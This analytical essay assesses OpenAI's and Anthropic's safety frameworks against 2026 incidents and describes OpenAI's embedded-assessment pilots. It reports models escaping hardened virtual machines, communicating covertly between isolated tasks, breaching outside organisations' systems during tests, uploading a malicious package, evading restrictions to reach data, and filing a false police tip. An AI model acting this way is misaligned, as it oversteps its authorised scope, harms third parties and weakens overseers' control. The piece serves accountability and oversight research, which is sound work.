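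Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. If the Journal was right, a later model in the same family had got worse at this. Developers need a plan for when a fault returns after they think they have fixed it, and this comes close to that case. One recurrence is weak evidence that the whole method is failing, and OpenAI may have traced it to an ordinary mistake in training. But its published rules don't require anyone to ask whether the method or an ordinary mistake was to blame.

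On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its own defences. The models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The post then discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI said in its risk statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The statement also included a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them.

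In May, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so it paused, resumed and released two Critical-era models under the old framework and rules it wrote as it went.

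### Promise and conduct

The table sets what OpenAI had written before July against what it did over the following months.

| Part of the plan | Written beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the Critical level | An attack that OpenAI noticed a week late, then a finding that it couldn't rule out Critical |
| Action | Halt further development | Two weeks without some training, the largest run on hold, smaller runs allowed |
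| Authority | Leadership, advised by a safety committee and overseen by the board | OpenAI's own decision at each step |
| Means | No reserve | Engineers and computing power taken from other work |
| End condition | Safeguards that OpenAI has yet to specify | Requirements written during the pause, which OpenAI judged that it had met |
| Rehearsal | None for a halt | None before July, simulated attacks on the defences afterwards |

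OpenAI's written plans covered the trigger in the most detail, but it contributed little at first, because in July an accident served its purpose instead. The trigger was more useful in August, when it gave OpenAI a word for the danger that outsiders already understood and could hold the company to. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, which is quick for a company about to launch a product.

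The company improvised most of its response. Checking research jobs one at a time to see which could safely resume was sensible, but a rehearsal gets that kind of work done in advance. A company that had practised a halt would have known which jobs could reach the internet, and might have discovered the agents' message board.

The end condition worked much as its wording suggested. OpenAI wrote the standard while it was losing time, then concluded that it had met the standard. The standard may have been a good one, but nobody outside the company had the information to check, and OpenAI had not yet released its full technical account of the attack when it announced the new safeguards on 18 August.

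The public record has the least detail about who made the decisions. OpenAI's announcements use "we" and don't mention whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended restarting the large run or whether anyone disagreed. The September guidelines should improve this, because each future run will have a written case, a dissent report and a list of people who could have stopped it. OpenAI's internal overseers will be able to read these documents, but the public may not be able to.

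### Anthropic's course

Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer and did not pause. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. The scan overlooked some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff discovered a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

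In one of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they were doing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

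At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in the documents it published with earlier models, so it had known about them but had not managed to remove them.

Between the first disclosures and that admission, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic concluded that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards laid out in the report. It reasoned that these safeguards prevent the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

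This is partly right. The incidents all happened in tests that ran without the protections Anthropic puts on its released models, so they don't show that those protections fail. Claude also didn't break out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's models had. But a developer always has to test some models without full protection, and the remaining safeguard in these tests was to keep the internet connection off. Everyone wrongly believed it was off. The report also depended on Anthropic knowing what its models had done, and that same month the company found an incident it had missed.

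Anthropic did what its policy required. The policy commits the company to report risks and to strongly consider a pause, and Anthropic reported at length. If the promise it dropped in February had still been in force, Anthropic would at least have had to argue publicly over whether its safeguards were adequate, and to halt if it lost the argument.

Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other things, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data it should not have had. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these incidents much less serious than the earlier ones and their effects minimal. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though it had published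 no criteria for when it would do so.

In one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Meta and Google had similar accidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Both companies confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Four of the leading developers had therefore made much the same mistake within a few months, so it is hard to blame one company's carelessness.

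The two main cases are weak evidence that written rules work. OpenAI, which had a halt clause, paused, and the company that had removed its own clause did not. But OpenAI's accident was worse, and its pause began before the clause applied. Two companies are also too few to prove much.

### Whether the frameworks worked

People who think the frameworks worked can point to OpenAI's pause in development, which Forlini notes was the company's first over safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* repeats Axios's suggestion that no frontier developer had slowed down one of its own models over cyber risk before. No law required OpenAI to do this, and its closest rival was publicly explaining why it would carry on. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have used its competitor clause, a step it would have had to announce.

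The cost is hard to measure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for OpenAI. The delays will have cost more. OpenAI also put off going public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company describes pausing as a competitive disadvantage. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She thinks the length of a delay matters less than whether a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable standard.

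The less flattering reading is that OpenAI stopped because it had an accident. It had ignored a warning that might have prevented it, stopped only some of its training, and started again when it was satisfied with its own work. It may also have paused for selfish reasons. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, considered the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The head of safety systems and several other senior people had already left.

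This second reading fits the events of July and August better. Before the attack, OpenAI had a framework but did not monitor its models properly, even when employees asked it to. After the attack, almost any company would have stopped for a while, with or without a framework, because it could not be sure that its models were contained. A two-week pause shows that OpenAI can stop briefly when stopping is easy to justify to staff, customers and investors.

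The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the more favourable reading. No harm to an outside company had been reported, and OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is the kind of decision a safety framework should produce. However, it applied an alignment standard from its newer internal practice, and the Critical threshold would not have caught the fault.

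OpenAI also had a replacement ready within about two months. No event in 2026 tested what a developer does when the next model also fails, or when a halt lasts long enough for a rival to take a permanent lead.

### What outside assessors can settle

Many of these disputes continue because only the companies have the evidence. That could change if outside evaluators get the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments be continuous, cover at least the monitoring, security and alignment of models used internally, and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly.

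OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that METR can set its own priorities within that run.

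Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, whether models do this in tests or in everyday use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

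Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar faults. They can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, along with some of the safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

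Assessors with this sort of access can check whether a monitoring system covers the runs it is supposed to cover, the issue the two employees tried to raise with OpenAI's executives. They can find out whether a model that passes the alignment tests behaves differently elsewhere. Their presence may also make companies examine their own records more closely. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

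The assessors can publish only some of what they learn. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce could not have told the public its findings about that model. The board's Safety and Security Committee would still receive the complete report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less reasonable if the assessors find that the company should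 stop.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved. An employee with a worry like the one in the ignored emails might hesitate to raise it if OpenAI had to be involved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

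Even full access would leave the hardest decisions with the companies. An assessor can report how often a model deceives its testers, but the company still has to decide whether that is too often. The published terms don't let an assessor halt a run. An assessor also can't establish, in six weeks with current models, whether the same training methods will work on much more capable ones. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have yet to agree on the terms. Transluce's first team was due to start work more than three months after OpenAI restarted its largest run.
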